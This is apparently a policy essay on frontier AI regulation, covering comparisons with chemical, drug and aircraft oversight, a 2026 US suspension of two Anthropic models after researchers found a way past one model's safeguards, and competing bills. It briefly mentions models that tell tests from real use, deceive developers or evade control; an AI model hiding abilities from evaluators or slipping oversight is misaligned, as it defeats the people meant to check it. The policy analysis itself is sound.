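The two groups of researchers disagree less than their language suggests, and California's lawmakers acted on where they agree. In June 2025 Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written for a working group that advised Governor Newsom. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a digital rights group, had praised the draft for its "evidence-seeking policy" and cited Casper and colleagues in the same comments. That September Newsom, who had vetoed an earlier bill partly for lack of evidence, signed one that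 requires companies to produce evidence.

### The case that the evidence is still too weak

Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, set a stricter condition in December 2024. In a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, he argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". His firm's founders later financed the campaign against strict AI laws, so he has an obvious interest. But his objection is more useful than President Trump's remark that AI takeover is a hoax, because Casado specifies what evidence would answer it.

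Casado wrote before the incidents of 2026, but a sceptic could accept that they all happened and still apply his test. People broke into computers long before AI agents did, and the law already forbids it. A model that finds thousands of software flaws can help the people who repair them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. It is also uncertain how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still stops people from making biological weapons. METR had better access than most but couldn't produce a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. The sceptic could conclude that nobody has shown how much harm AI adds, or that any particular rule would reduce it.

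Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, go further and reject attempts to put a probability on the risk from AI that matches human abilities, because there are no past data to check it against. If they are right, a lawmaker who relies on the 5% in the example above is treating a guess as a calculation.

These are good reasons to be careful about rules that would keep useful models off the market, but they are much weaker objections to compulsory testing. To measure the marginal risk of an unreleased model, somebody has to compare what people can do with it and without it, and only the developer can supply the model. A sceptic who wants this evidence but opposes any duty to produce it has to rely on companies to volunteer results that may hurt them. Leaving the law alone also involves a guess, because it is sensible only if the danger is small. Still, sceptics are right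 that supporters of a rule should have to show that it works, and few of the proposals in Congress include any plan to find out whether they do.

### Three older industries

Governments have had to decide who must produce evidence about other dangerous products. The most important difference between their rules is what happens when that evidence is missing.

| Product | Who produces the data | Who decides | What happens if data are missing |
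|---|---|---|---|
| New chemicals, US, 1976 to 2016 | The manufacturer, if it chose to test or the government ordered it to | The government, if it acted in time | The manufacturer could usually go ahead |
| Chemicals, EU, since 2007 | The manufacturer or importer | The company assesses the risk; the authorities can restrict the chemical | The company may not sell the chemical |
| Medicines, US | The company that wants to sell the drug | The government | The drug stays off the market |
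| Aircraft, US | The manufacturer | The government, which delegates much of the checking | The design gets no certificate |
| Frontier models, US state disclosure laws | The developer | The developer | The developer may face a fine |

### Chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 declared that manufacturers should be responsible for developing data about their chemicals, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) often needed evidence of its own before it could require them to do so. To order tests, it had to find that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large amounts and many people might come into contact with it. It also had to show that existing data were inadequate.

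About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when the EPA began its reviews. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in 2005 that the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of them. A company with a new chemical had to notify the agency 90 days before making it and submit the data it already had, but it didn't have to produce more. Only about 15% of these notices included health or safety tests. Companies had to report any substantial risk their tests found, so those that didn't test had nothing to report.

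The courts made matters worse. After about ten years of work, the EPA banned most uses of asbestos in 1989. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban two years later, partly because the agency hadn't shown that milder measures would fail. Congress changed the law in 2016. The EPA can now order tests without first finding a risk, and it must rule on a new chemical before production starts.

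The EU had already shifted the burden to companies. Under its REACH regulation, which came into force in 2007, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical each year must register it and supply safety data, on the principle of "no data, no market". Larger quantities require more data, and companies that sell the same chemical share their studies. REACH has produced a great deal of information, but not all of it is good. The European Chemicals Agency's checks often found important information missing. The law originally required the agency to check at least 5% of the registrations in each quantity range, and the EU later raised that minimum to 20%.

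The American law shows why an AI statute should not require officials to show a danger before they can demand tests. REACH avoids this problem, but under a similar rule for AI, a developer could comply by submitting many weak tests unless someone competent reviewed them.

The comparison between chemicals and AI models fails on testing. A chemical has the same properties in every laboratory, and toxicologists have standard ways to measure them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI models, unlike chemicals, increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could escape notice before release. Computing power is also a worse guide to what a model will do than tonnage is to how many people a chemical will reach.

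### Medicines

American drug law put the burden of proof on the seller only after two disasters. In 1937 a liquid medicine killed more than 100 people. The company that sold it hadn't tested whether it was poisonous, and the law didn't require it to. The following year Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could go ahead if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't object within 60 days.

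In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the FDA, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She thought the safety data were poor but couldn't prove that the drug was dangerous. Instead, she repeatedly declared the application incomplete, despite the company's complaints. Each time, this restarted the 60-day period after which approval was automatic. By the end of 1961 doctors in Europe had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects in thousands of children. In 1962 Congress abolished automatic approval and required companies to prove with properly controlled studies that their drugs worked.

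Kelsey's case shows how much the default matters. If she had done nothing for two months, thalidomide would have gone on the American market despite the same gap in the data. OpenAI's blueprint for testing frontier models would let a developer go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, which is close to the rule that Congress abandoned in 1962. CAISI would be likely to miss deadlines because of its budget.

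The drug system also requires a kind of evidence that nobody yet has for AI. A drug has a stated use and dose, and a trial can compare patients who take it with patients who don't. A general-purpose model has millions of uses, most of them unknown to its makers. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that a company usually can't make a pill more dangerous after shipping it, while a bank can become unsafe overnight if its internal controls fail. They think a widely used AI system is more like the bank. Regulators would therefore need to do more than approve a system before sale.

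Time is another obstacle. Amodei says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through the FDA or its European counterpart, and an AI developer might replace its best model many times in that period. He wants these agencies to relax some requirements because he expects AI to produce better drugs faster than the present system can review them. He supports binding AI rules, yet he thinks regulators can demand too much proof. Deaths among patients waiting for a good drug are harder to count than deaths caused by a bad one, and a slow AI regulator could cause similarly hidden harm.

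### Aircraft

Amodei's preferred model for regulation is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An aircraft maker must show that a new design meets the FAA's safety standards before the agency certifies it. Much of the evidence comes from the maker's own tests, as it does for frontier models.

Aviation's safety system has worked very well overall, which *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes to precautions built into the equipment and the routines of the people who use it. Aircraft have back-up systems, so one failure seldom causes a crash. A few competent organisations do most of the work and can share what they learn from accidents. Hardly anyone opposes strict control in principle. Frontier AI also has only a few large developers, but there is no comparable agreement that it needs strict control.

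The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so the law lets it delegate. Employees paid by Boeing carry out many of the checks on the agency's behalf. They know the aircraft better than any visiting official could, and for years the arrangement looked like a sensible way to use their expertise.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. During development, Boeing made the software more powerful and let it operate in more situations. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training airline pilots would need. Those officials therefore left the software out of the training requirements.

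A House committee that investigated the crashes found that some Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf had known about problems and hadn't passed them on. The FAA had delegated routine checks to Boeing, and had also come to depend on the company to tell it which parts of the design deserved attention.

The agency also had evidence that it didn't act on firmly enough. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if the software wasn't fixed. The FAA warned pilots but let the planes fly while Boeing worked on a repair. Two days after the second crash, when China and the EU had already grounded the plane, the FAA said that it saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". It grounded the plane the next day. Boeing had been required to prove that the plane was safe before certification, but once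 it was certified, the FAA acted as though somebody had to prove that it was dangerous.

A law on frontier AI could make the same mistake if it required good evidence before a model's release but left officials to prove danger afterwards. In 2020, Congress responded to the crashes by requiring manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems and giving the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. An AI regulator that relied on evaluators inside the companies would need similar powers, and enough expertise of its own to notice what the evaluators left out.

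Aviation regulators also have an established safety standard, which AI regulators lack. They require any system whose failure would be catastrophic to fail less than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can support such a claim with physics, component tests and decades of accident records. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a model that might deceive its developer, so for now an AI regulator would have to ask developers to help create a standard.

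## When the state stops a release

In June 2026, the US government forced a frontier model off the market under export law. It used export law because it had no AI statute comparable to the aviation safety statute that lets the FAA ground an aircraft.

### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, the version for general use, had strong safeguards to prevent people from using it to find or exploit flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners who defend computer systems. On 10 June the company published a policy framework that would give the government legal authority to block dangerous models.

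Two days later, the Commerce Department blocked access to two of Anthropic's models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter citing national security authorities arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, with no specific details of the concern. The department ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

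According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the information behind the order came from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The government learned of their report, but Anthropic doesn't say who passed it on. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude, though it also develops its own models. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total helping to test Fable 5's safeguards. Yet the finding that alarmed officials came from a business partner that no disclosure law requires to report anything.

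Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Officials at first gave it only verbal evidence. After studying the report, the company tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including some from competitors, could produce the same results. If that is right, attackers lost very little when Fable 5 became unavailable. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, and it had a product used by hundreds of millions of people at stake. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could have confirmed this publicly if officials hadn't already told it to stop publishing its evaluations. eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* (2026) reports that dozens of cybersecurity leaders also questioned the government's concerns.

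The government never published its reasons. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports, citing anonymous sources, that officials may have feared a group linked to China could use the weakness to reach Mythos's abilities.

There is a reasonable case for what the officials did. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and only safeguards separate it from the public version. An official who hears on a Friday that those safeguards have a weakness can't know by evening how serious it is. A few days without a product would do far less harm than a successful attack on a power grid. But this argument justifies a short pause better than a long one, and it doesn't explain why the order concerned only foreigners, since an American criminal could have used the same weakness.

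### The law behind the order

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that officials most likely used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, in what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for any activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Nationality mattered because American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order could apply inside Anthropic's own offices.

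The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular customers. Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented, because it covered foreigners everywhere and models that had previously faced no export restrictions. It was also the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to a legal analysis by Greenberg Traurig on Mondaq. The firm's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that developers may now need ways to check their users' nationality.

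Another law firm, Spencer Fane, objects that the government pulled a commercial product without notice to customers or a formal process, under an order backed by criminal penalties. The order's connection to weapons of mass destruction also looks weak if officials were worried about software flaws, although nobody can be sure without seeing the letter. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the government lifted the order before any court ruled on these questions.

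Just Security also couldn't tell why the government had singled out Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, so some observers suspected a grudge. Anthropic's test results make this suspicion harder to dismiss, because if other companies' models could do the same things, the government should have restricted those too or left Fable 5 alone. The department could have addressed the suspicion by publishing what the threat was, how a company could remove it, and whether other models were likely to have the same problem.

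Anthropic supported blocking unsafe models through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but said that this order was none of those things. It also argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so applying the same standard to all of them would halt nearly all new releases. That is probably true, since no developer claims perfect safeguards. But Anthropic was guessing at the standard, because the government hadn't given one.

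### How access returned

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the more dangerous of the two models, to a set of American organisations. His letter, quoted in Fortune (2026), said that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. It made sense for Mythos 5 to return first, because officials could decide who got it but not who used Fable 5.

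By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to stop the technique Amazon had reported. Anthropic says it works in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests from programmers.

According to The Next Web, Lutnick's conditions were that Anthropic would tell the government about any malicious use it found, search for security risks and deal with them, and contribute to standards for later models. Anthropic also said it would give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work beside government testers, and provide computing power for their research. Through a coercive order, the government therefore obtained much of what it can only request under its testing programme. But it obtained these promises only from Anthropic, which had lost a product for 18 days, and not from its competitors.

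Lutnick announced that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Executive Order 14409, signed ten days before the suspension, included a promise not to create a licence for new models, but for 18 days Anthropic needed something very similar to a licence.

### What a blocking power has to specify

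The June order left at least six things unclear that a statute could settle.

Governments must decide how dangerous a model must be before the state can act. Anthropic has proposed a way to score weaknesses in safeguards and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A weakness scores higher if it gives an attacker abilities that existing tools don't, works for many kinds of attack, takes little effort to use, and is easy to find. Scores like these would have helped officials explain what alarmed them. But existing tools include other AI models. If every developer released an equally dangerous model, a weakness in any one of them would give attackers little they couldn't get from the others, and regulators could have no reason to stop any of them.

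The statute also needs a standard of proof. Officials who must prove that an attack is coming may have to wait until it has started, but letting them act on a rumour would allow any company to stop a rival's release by spreading one. The statute should probably let officials pause a release for a few days on weak evidence and require much stronger evidence for a longer pause.

A cabinet secretary can halt a release within hours and has access to classified information, but serves a president who may have friends and enemies in the industry. A judge is more independent but will usually know less about AI. Whoever decides, the order should expire on a fixed date unless the government renews it with better evidence. Otherwise an agency that has stopped a release has little reason to hurry its investigation.

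An appeal is useful only if the company can see the evidence against it, which is difficult when some of that evidence is secret. To guard against favouritism, the law should require officials to treat equally dangerous models alike and to give their reasons to someone outside the administration.

### The FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The Act addresses each of these points in detail.

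The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does. An order could cover development, release or a company's internal use, and it could apply only to certain users or last only until the developer added a particular safeguard. A narrower order of this kind might have spared most customers in June.

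The procedure has these stages:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary determination that the risk exists. He must warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem first, unless he explains in writing why there is no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. An officer he chooses may conduct the hearing, but the secretary must make the final decision within 30 days of the request. The developer sees the information behind the order, and the secretary has to show "adequate evidence" for it.
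3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings, which lasts 90 days. He can renew it, but only with a new finding each time.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Anyone who broke an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. Anyone who did so wilfully would also face up to ten years in prison. Congress would get a copy of every order within three days.

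If this law had applied in June, Lutnick could still have stopped Fable 5 that Friday evening, but he would have had to describe the danger and say what would end the order. If Anthropic had requested a hearing the next day, Lutnick, as secretary, would have ruled on his own order and had until 13 July to do so. The actual suspension ended on 30 June, so it could have ended before he had to prove anything. Until he issued a final order, courts could have reviewed the provisional one only on constitutional grounds.

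It isn't clear whether the weakness in Fable 5 would have met the bill's definition of a catastrophic risk. A model can meet it by giving help with a weapon, including a cyber weapon, if that help "is not publicly available". Anthropic could have argued that competitors' models already gave the public the same help. But the bill exempts information that people can get from a source "other than a foundation model", which suggests that another company's AI doesn't count. Congress should settle whether a developer can defend a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's before it passes the bill.

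To prevent favouritism, the bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A company could sue over an order issued in any other way. This protection is valuable, but it depends on the reason officials give. They could probably still use export law if they said they were restricting a model to protect ordinary trade secrets or to keep it from a foreign competitor.

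Two other provisions could cause trouble. The secretary must include a technical assessment with his finding only if he has already published methods for making one, so he could avoid the assessment by not publishing any methods. The department could also raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with computing power below the threshold, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

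The bill would also give the secretary better evidence than officials had in June. Developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, which SB 53 doesn't require. Private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would assess the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The assessors, who would have to be independent of the AI industry, would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is much harder than judging whether a company has followed its own framework.

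### The European Commission's powers

EU law already allows a regulator to remove a model from the market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a danger.

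Article 93 of the act then lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The act calls this a "request", but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

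The law defines the penalty more clearly than the conditions for imposing it. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, a broad term that includes harm to public health, security and fundamental rights. The clause on recalls requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the law sets the loosest condition for a recall, the harshest measure, though a court would probably expect at least as much evidence for it as for an order to reduce a risk.

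The Commission must give reasons for a restriction and normally allow the developer at least ten working days to respond, but it can skip the response period in an emergency. The developer can challenge the restriction in the EU's courts. The act sets no expiry date for a restriction, so a developer that thinks the danger has passed has to persuade the Commission or a judge to lift it. The Commission's power also ends at the EU's borders, so a recalled model could continue to run in the United States, and an attacker there could still use it against a European hospital.

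### A compulsory test that can't stop a model

OpenAI's June blueprint includes a compulsory CAISI test that couldn't block a release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that this requirement's strength would depend on CAISI's capacity. If CAISI could examine every model before its deadline, a developer releasing a model that tested badly would at least have to do so despite the result.

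Khan's larger worry is that Congress might override SB 53 before the federal system works, leaving developers for a time with neither state rules nor effective federal ones. Congress can override state laws in a day, but the tests, definitions and assessors that the blueprint relies on could take years to develop. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control, or how close AI is to improving itself. Khan mentions a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, the government still hadn't settled which incidents must be reported.

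She also questions the blueprint's reliance on private assessors, because government staff might examine the roughly five frontier developers faster and more independently. She thinks liability might matter more than the test. A company that expected to pay for severe harm would have a reason to act on a bad result even if nobody could order it to. But the blueprint states liability only as a general principle and leaves the rules to Congress.

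A compulsory test would probably have changed little in June. The government had already helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before release, and its concern came from a later report. Such a test would be more useful alongside a power like the one in the FRONTIER Act, because the secretary could base an order on CAISI's results instead of a report from another company.

### Anthropic's draft bill

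On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

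Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would examine developers and their models periodically. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the department. To stop the model, department officials would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

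The draft would also require safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. In exchange, it would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and critical incident reporting.

| | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft | OpenAI's blueprint |
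|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious systemic risk, or a measure that is "necessary and appropriate" | Present or impending risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale, from three causes | None, because CAISI can't block |
| Proof | The Commission's evaluation and stated reasons | A preliminary determination at first, then written findings | Enough to persuade a judge | Not applicable |
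| Who decides | European Commission | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The developer |
| Time limit | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | None reported | The developer can go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline |
| Appeal | EU courts | Department hearing, then a federal court after a final order | Ordinary appeal from a judge's order | Not applicable |
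| Protection against favouritism | Reasons and usually a chance to respond | Reports to Congress; no other federal route for imminent catastrophic risks | Independent judge; no other federal route | The same test for all covered developers |
| State laws | Not applicable | July text overrides three kinds of state rule; November outline spares stricter ones | Overrides three kinds of state rule | Overrides state frontier safety laws |
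| Source | AI Act, articles 92 to 101 | U.S. House of Representatives; Broadband Breakfast | CNA; Business Today | Khan |

The draft would have given Anthropic strong protection in June. Commerce officials would have had to convince a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, and if Anthropic's account of the evidence is right, they would probably have failed. The company knows better than anyone the harm a hasty order does, so there is good reason to listen to it on this subject, and also to check its drafting for self-interest.

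### The reaction to the draft

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done, CNA reports. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, agreed and also argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, and that passing it could prevent stronger regulation later.

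Hashim is right that the government's present power is fast and broad. In June the Commerce Department stopped two models with one letter, and under the draft it would have needed a judge's approval. A judge can act within hours in an emergency, but only if officials have the evidence ready. Anthropic's best answer is that a court could decide export law doesn't cover such an order, which would leave the government with no power to stop a release. A clear statute would be safer for both sides, but the FRONTIER Act would provide one without requiring a judge's permission first.

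The draft is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic asked for in June. The framework that accompanied Amodei's essay said the government should be able to block models posing "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". The October draft required the risk to be imminent, which is a much stricter test. If a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen within two years, it poses a significant risk, but a judge might not call the risk imminent.

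The framework also said that Congress shouldn't override state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as the framework itself, and that until then "states should retain full authority to legislate". Anthropic's spokesperson said that the draft represented the framework's proposals. This claim has some support, because the framework suggested that legislators could start with a lighter approach and strengthen it over time. But Anthropic's draft probably didn't meet the company's own condition for overriding state laws.

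Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, observed that a company long seen as the safety-minded developer was now on the defensive. Some safety advocates described themselves as "viscerally angry". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that by 20 October Anthropic had said it would revise the draft. The episode is a good argument for publishing such drafts. Anthropic had shown this one to lawmakers privately, and critics could point out its weaknesses only because somebody leaked it.

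### The Congress elected in November 2026

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. For three years, that draft would have overridden state laws on how developers build models. In July, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought that overriding so many state laws would make it do more harm than good (*Congress Should Do Something*). Obernolte and Trahan later split up the draft, partly because as many as eight House committees would have had to consider it. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December vote, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

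The election upset this plan. Trahan's new outline of 19 November would override only state laws that protect the public less than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new ones. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

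Sparing the stricter state laws answers Bullock's objection, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". If the federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident but didn't require summaries of the risks from internal use, California's law would be weaker on reporting, because it allows 15 days, but stronger on summaries, because it requires them. Congress could avoid years of lawsuits by having courts compare the laws one duty at a time.

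The change also takes away the industry's main reason to support the bill. Companies wanted one set of national rules, and now they might get federal rules on top of the strictest state ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate relies on the group's own assumptions.

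Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House, enough to pass a bill without Republican votes. They will have 56 in the Senate, four short of the 60 that most bills need. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate. Some Republicans are interested in legislation. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, has drafted a bill on catastrophic risks with the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

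Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI development as "negative forces", but his own administration has already stopped a frontier model. So he may object less to a power to block releases than to the limits a statute would put on it. The FRONTIER Act would subject his officials to deadlines, hearings and court review, none of which they faced in June.

Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, hasn't ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own authority. A new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus plans to help write bills and to investigate quickly when an AI system malfunctions. It had more than two dozen members by the start of December.

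Disclosure and outside audits have the best chance of passing. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena's publication that large developers and safety advocates already supported them. He didn't list a power to block releases among the measures they supported, though the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked Congress for one.

States may act before Congress does. Democrats won six more governorships in November, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. SB 53 provides only for fines, so a state that wanted to stop a model would need a new law. Even the July version of the FRONTIER Act might allow such a law. It would override state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports, but it doesn't mention state orders to suspend a model.

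## Who should decide while there is no law

Congress might pass a frontier AI law in 2027, but developers are releasing models now. For the moment, developers decide what to build, what to sell and whom to refuse, and officials decide how much pressure to put on them. General laws on fraud, contracts and computer crime still apply, though none sets a limit on how dangerous a model may be.

Until there is a law, a company's obligations to the public depend partly on who should make these decisions. People who argue about this mostly appeal to expertise, legitimacy, conflicts of interest or competition.

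### Expertise and legitimacy

A model's developer knows more than anyone else about how it behaves, and a safe decision about the model requires that knowledge, but having it does not by itself entitle the developer to decide. The philosopher David Estlund pointed out in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that an expert can be correct and still face the question "what makes you boss?" A developer's engineers may be able to estimate the chance that their model helps a terrorist, but they have no special insight into how much of that risk other people should bear for the sake of better software.

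There is good reason to make officials listen to the engineers before they decide. An official who doesn't understand why a safeguard fails can't weigh the risk sensibly, and may ban something harmless or allow something terrible. A defender of the developers can argue from this that technical and moral questions are hard to separate in practice, but that doesn't show that the engineers should decide.

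The argument from legitimacy is that people who have to live with a decision should be able to remove whoever makes it. Frontier AI affects nearly everyone, and only elected officials answer to voters, so those officials should decide. But an election gives officials authority to act under the law, and Congress hasn't passed a law on frontier models. An official who improvises may be following only his own instructions. Also, most of the people an American model affects can't vote in American elections.

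Even so, voters can remove a bad official more easily than a bad chief executive. That advantage is largest when officials act in the open, because voters can't punish a decision they never hear about.

### Conflicts of interest and competition

James Madison wrote in 1787 that no man may be a judge in his own cause, because his interest would bias his judgement. A developer that stands to earn billions of dollars from a model is judging its own cause when it rates the model safe. Anyone else who made the decision would have interests too. Governments buy AI for their armies and spies and want to beat China, and an auditor may want to keep a client. It is enough if the judge's interests differ from the developer's and somebody else can overrule the judge. Courts can overrule the government, but without a law on frontier models they have little basis for overruling a developer's view of its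 own model's safety.

Companies tend to argue that a developer that holds back alone loses customers to competitors without making the public much safer, so only a rule that binds everyone can work.

How much the public gains when one developer pauses alone depends on the kind of danger. Suppose five developers each release a model, each with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. If one developer holds back, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%, which is an enormous benefit from one company's decision. But if the danger is an ability that the other four will sell to attackers anyway, the pause achieves almost nothing.

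Developers also argue that a lone pause could make matters worse, because a careful company would lose its influence over the others. In the example, the risk from each of the other four would have to rise by almost a quarter, from 10% to 12.3%, to cancel out the benefit of the pause. If the company that paused had a risk of only 2%, a rise to about 10.5% would be enough. The case against pausing is therefore strongest for the safest company, but a developer is badly placed to judge whether it is that company, because every developer would like to think so.

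### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its models' abilities got ahead of its safeguards. The February 2026 version dropped that commitment, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also said that evaluations often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one of the company's thresholds, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company could hardly achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should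 do.

These are serious reasons, and the trouble with evaluations is real, as METR found when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. A promise to pause matters only when keeping it means giving something up, and Anthropic withdrew this one as its models were becoming more dangerous and more profitable. In its defence, it had learned since 2023 that neither its rivals nor Congress had followed its example with a binding commitment to stop.

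Anthropic offers risk reports, outside reviewers and proposals for legislation in place of the promise. Critics answer that gathering evidence voluntarily restrains no one. If a reviewer told Anthropic not to release a model under any circumstances, the company could still release it. A law that only requires developers to publish their risks wouldn't prevent the release either. Defenders of the policy reply that a company can't pass a law, but it can make one more likely by publishing what it knows, inviting outsiders to criticise its reasoning and describing the safeguards that all developers should have.

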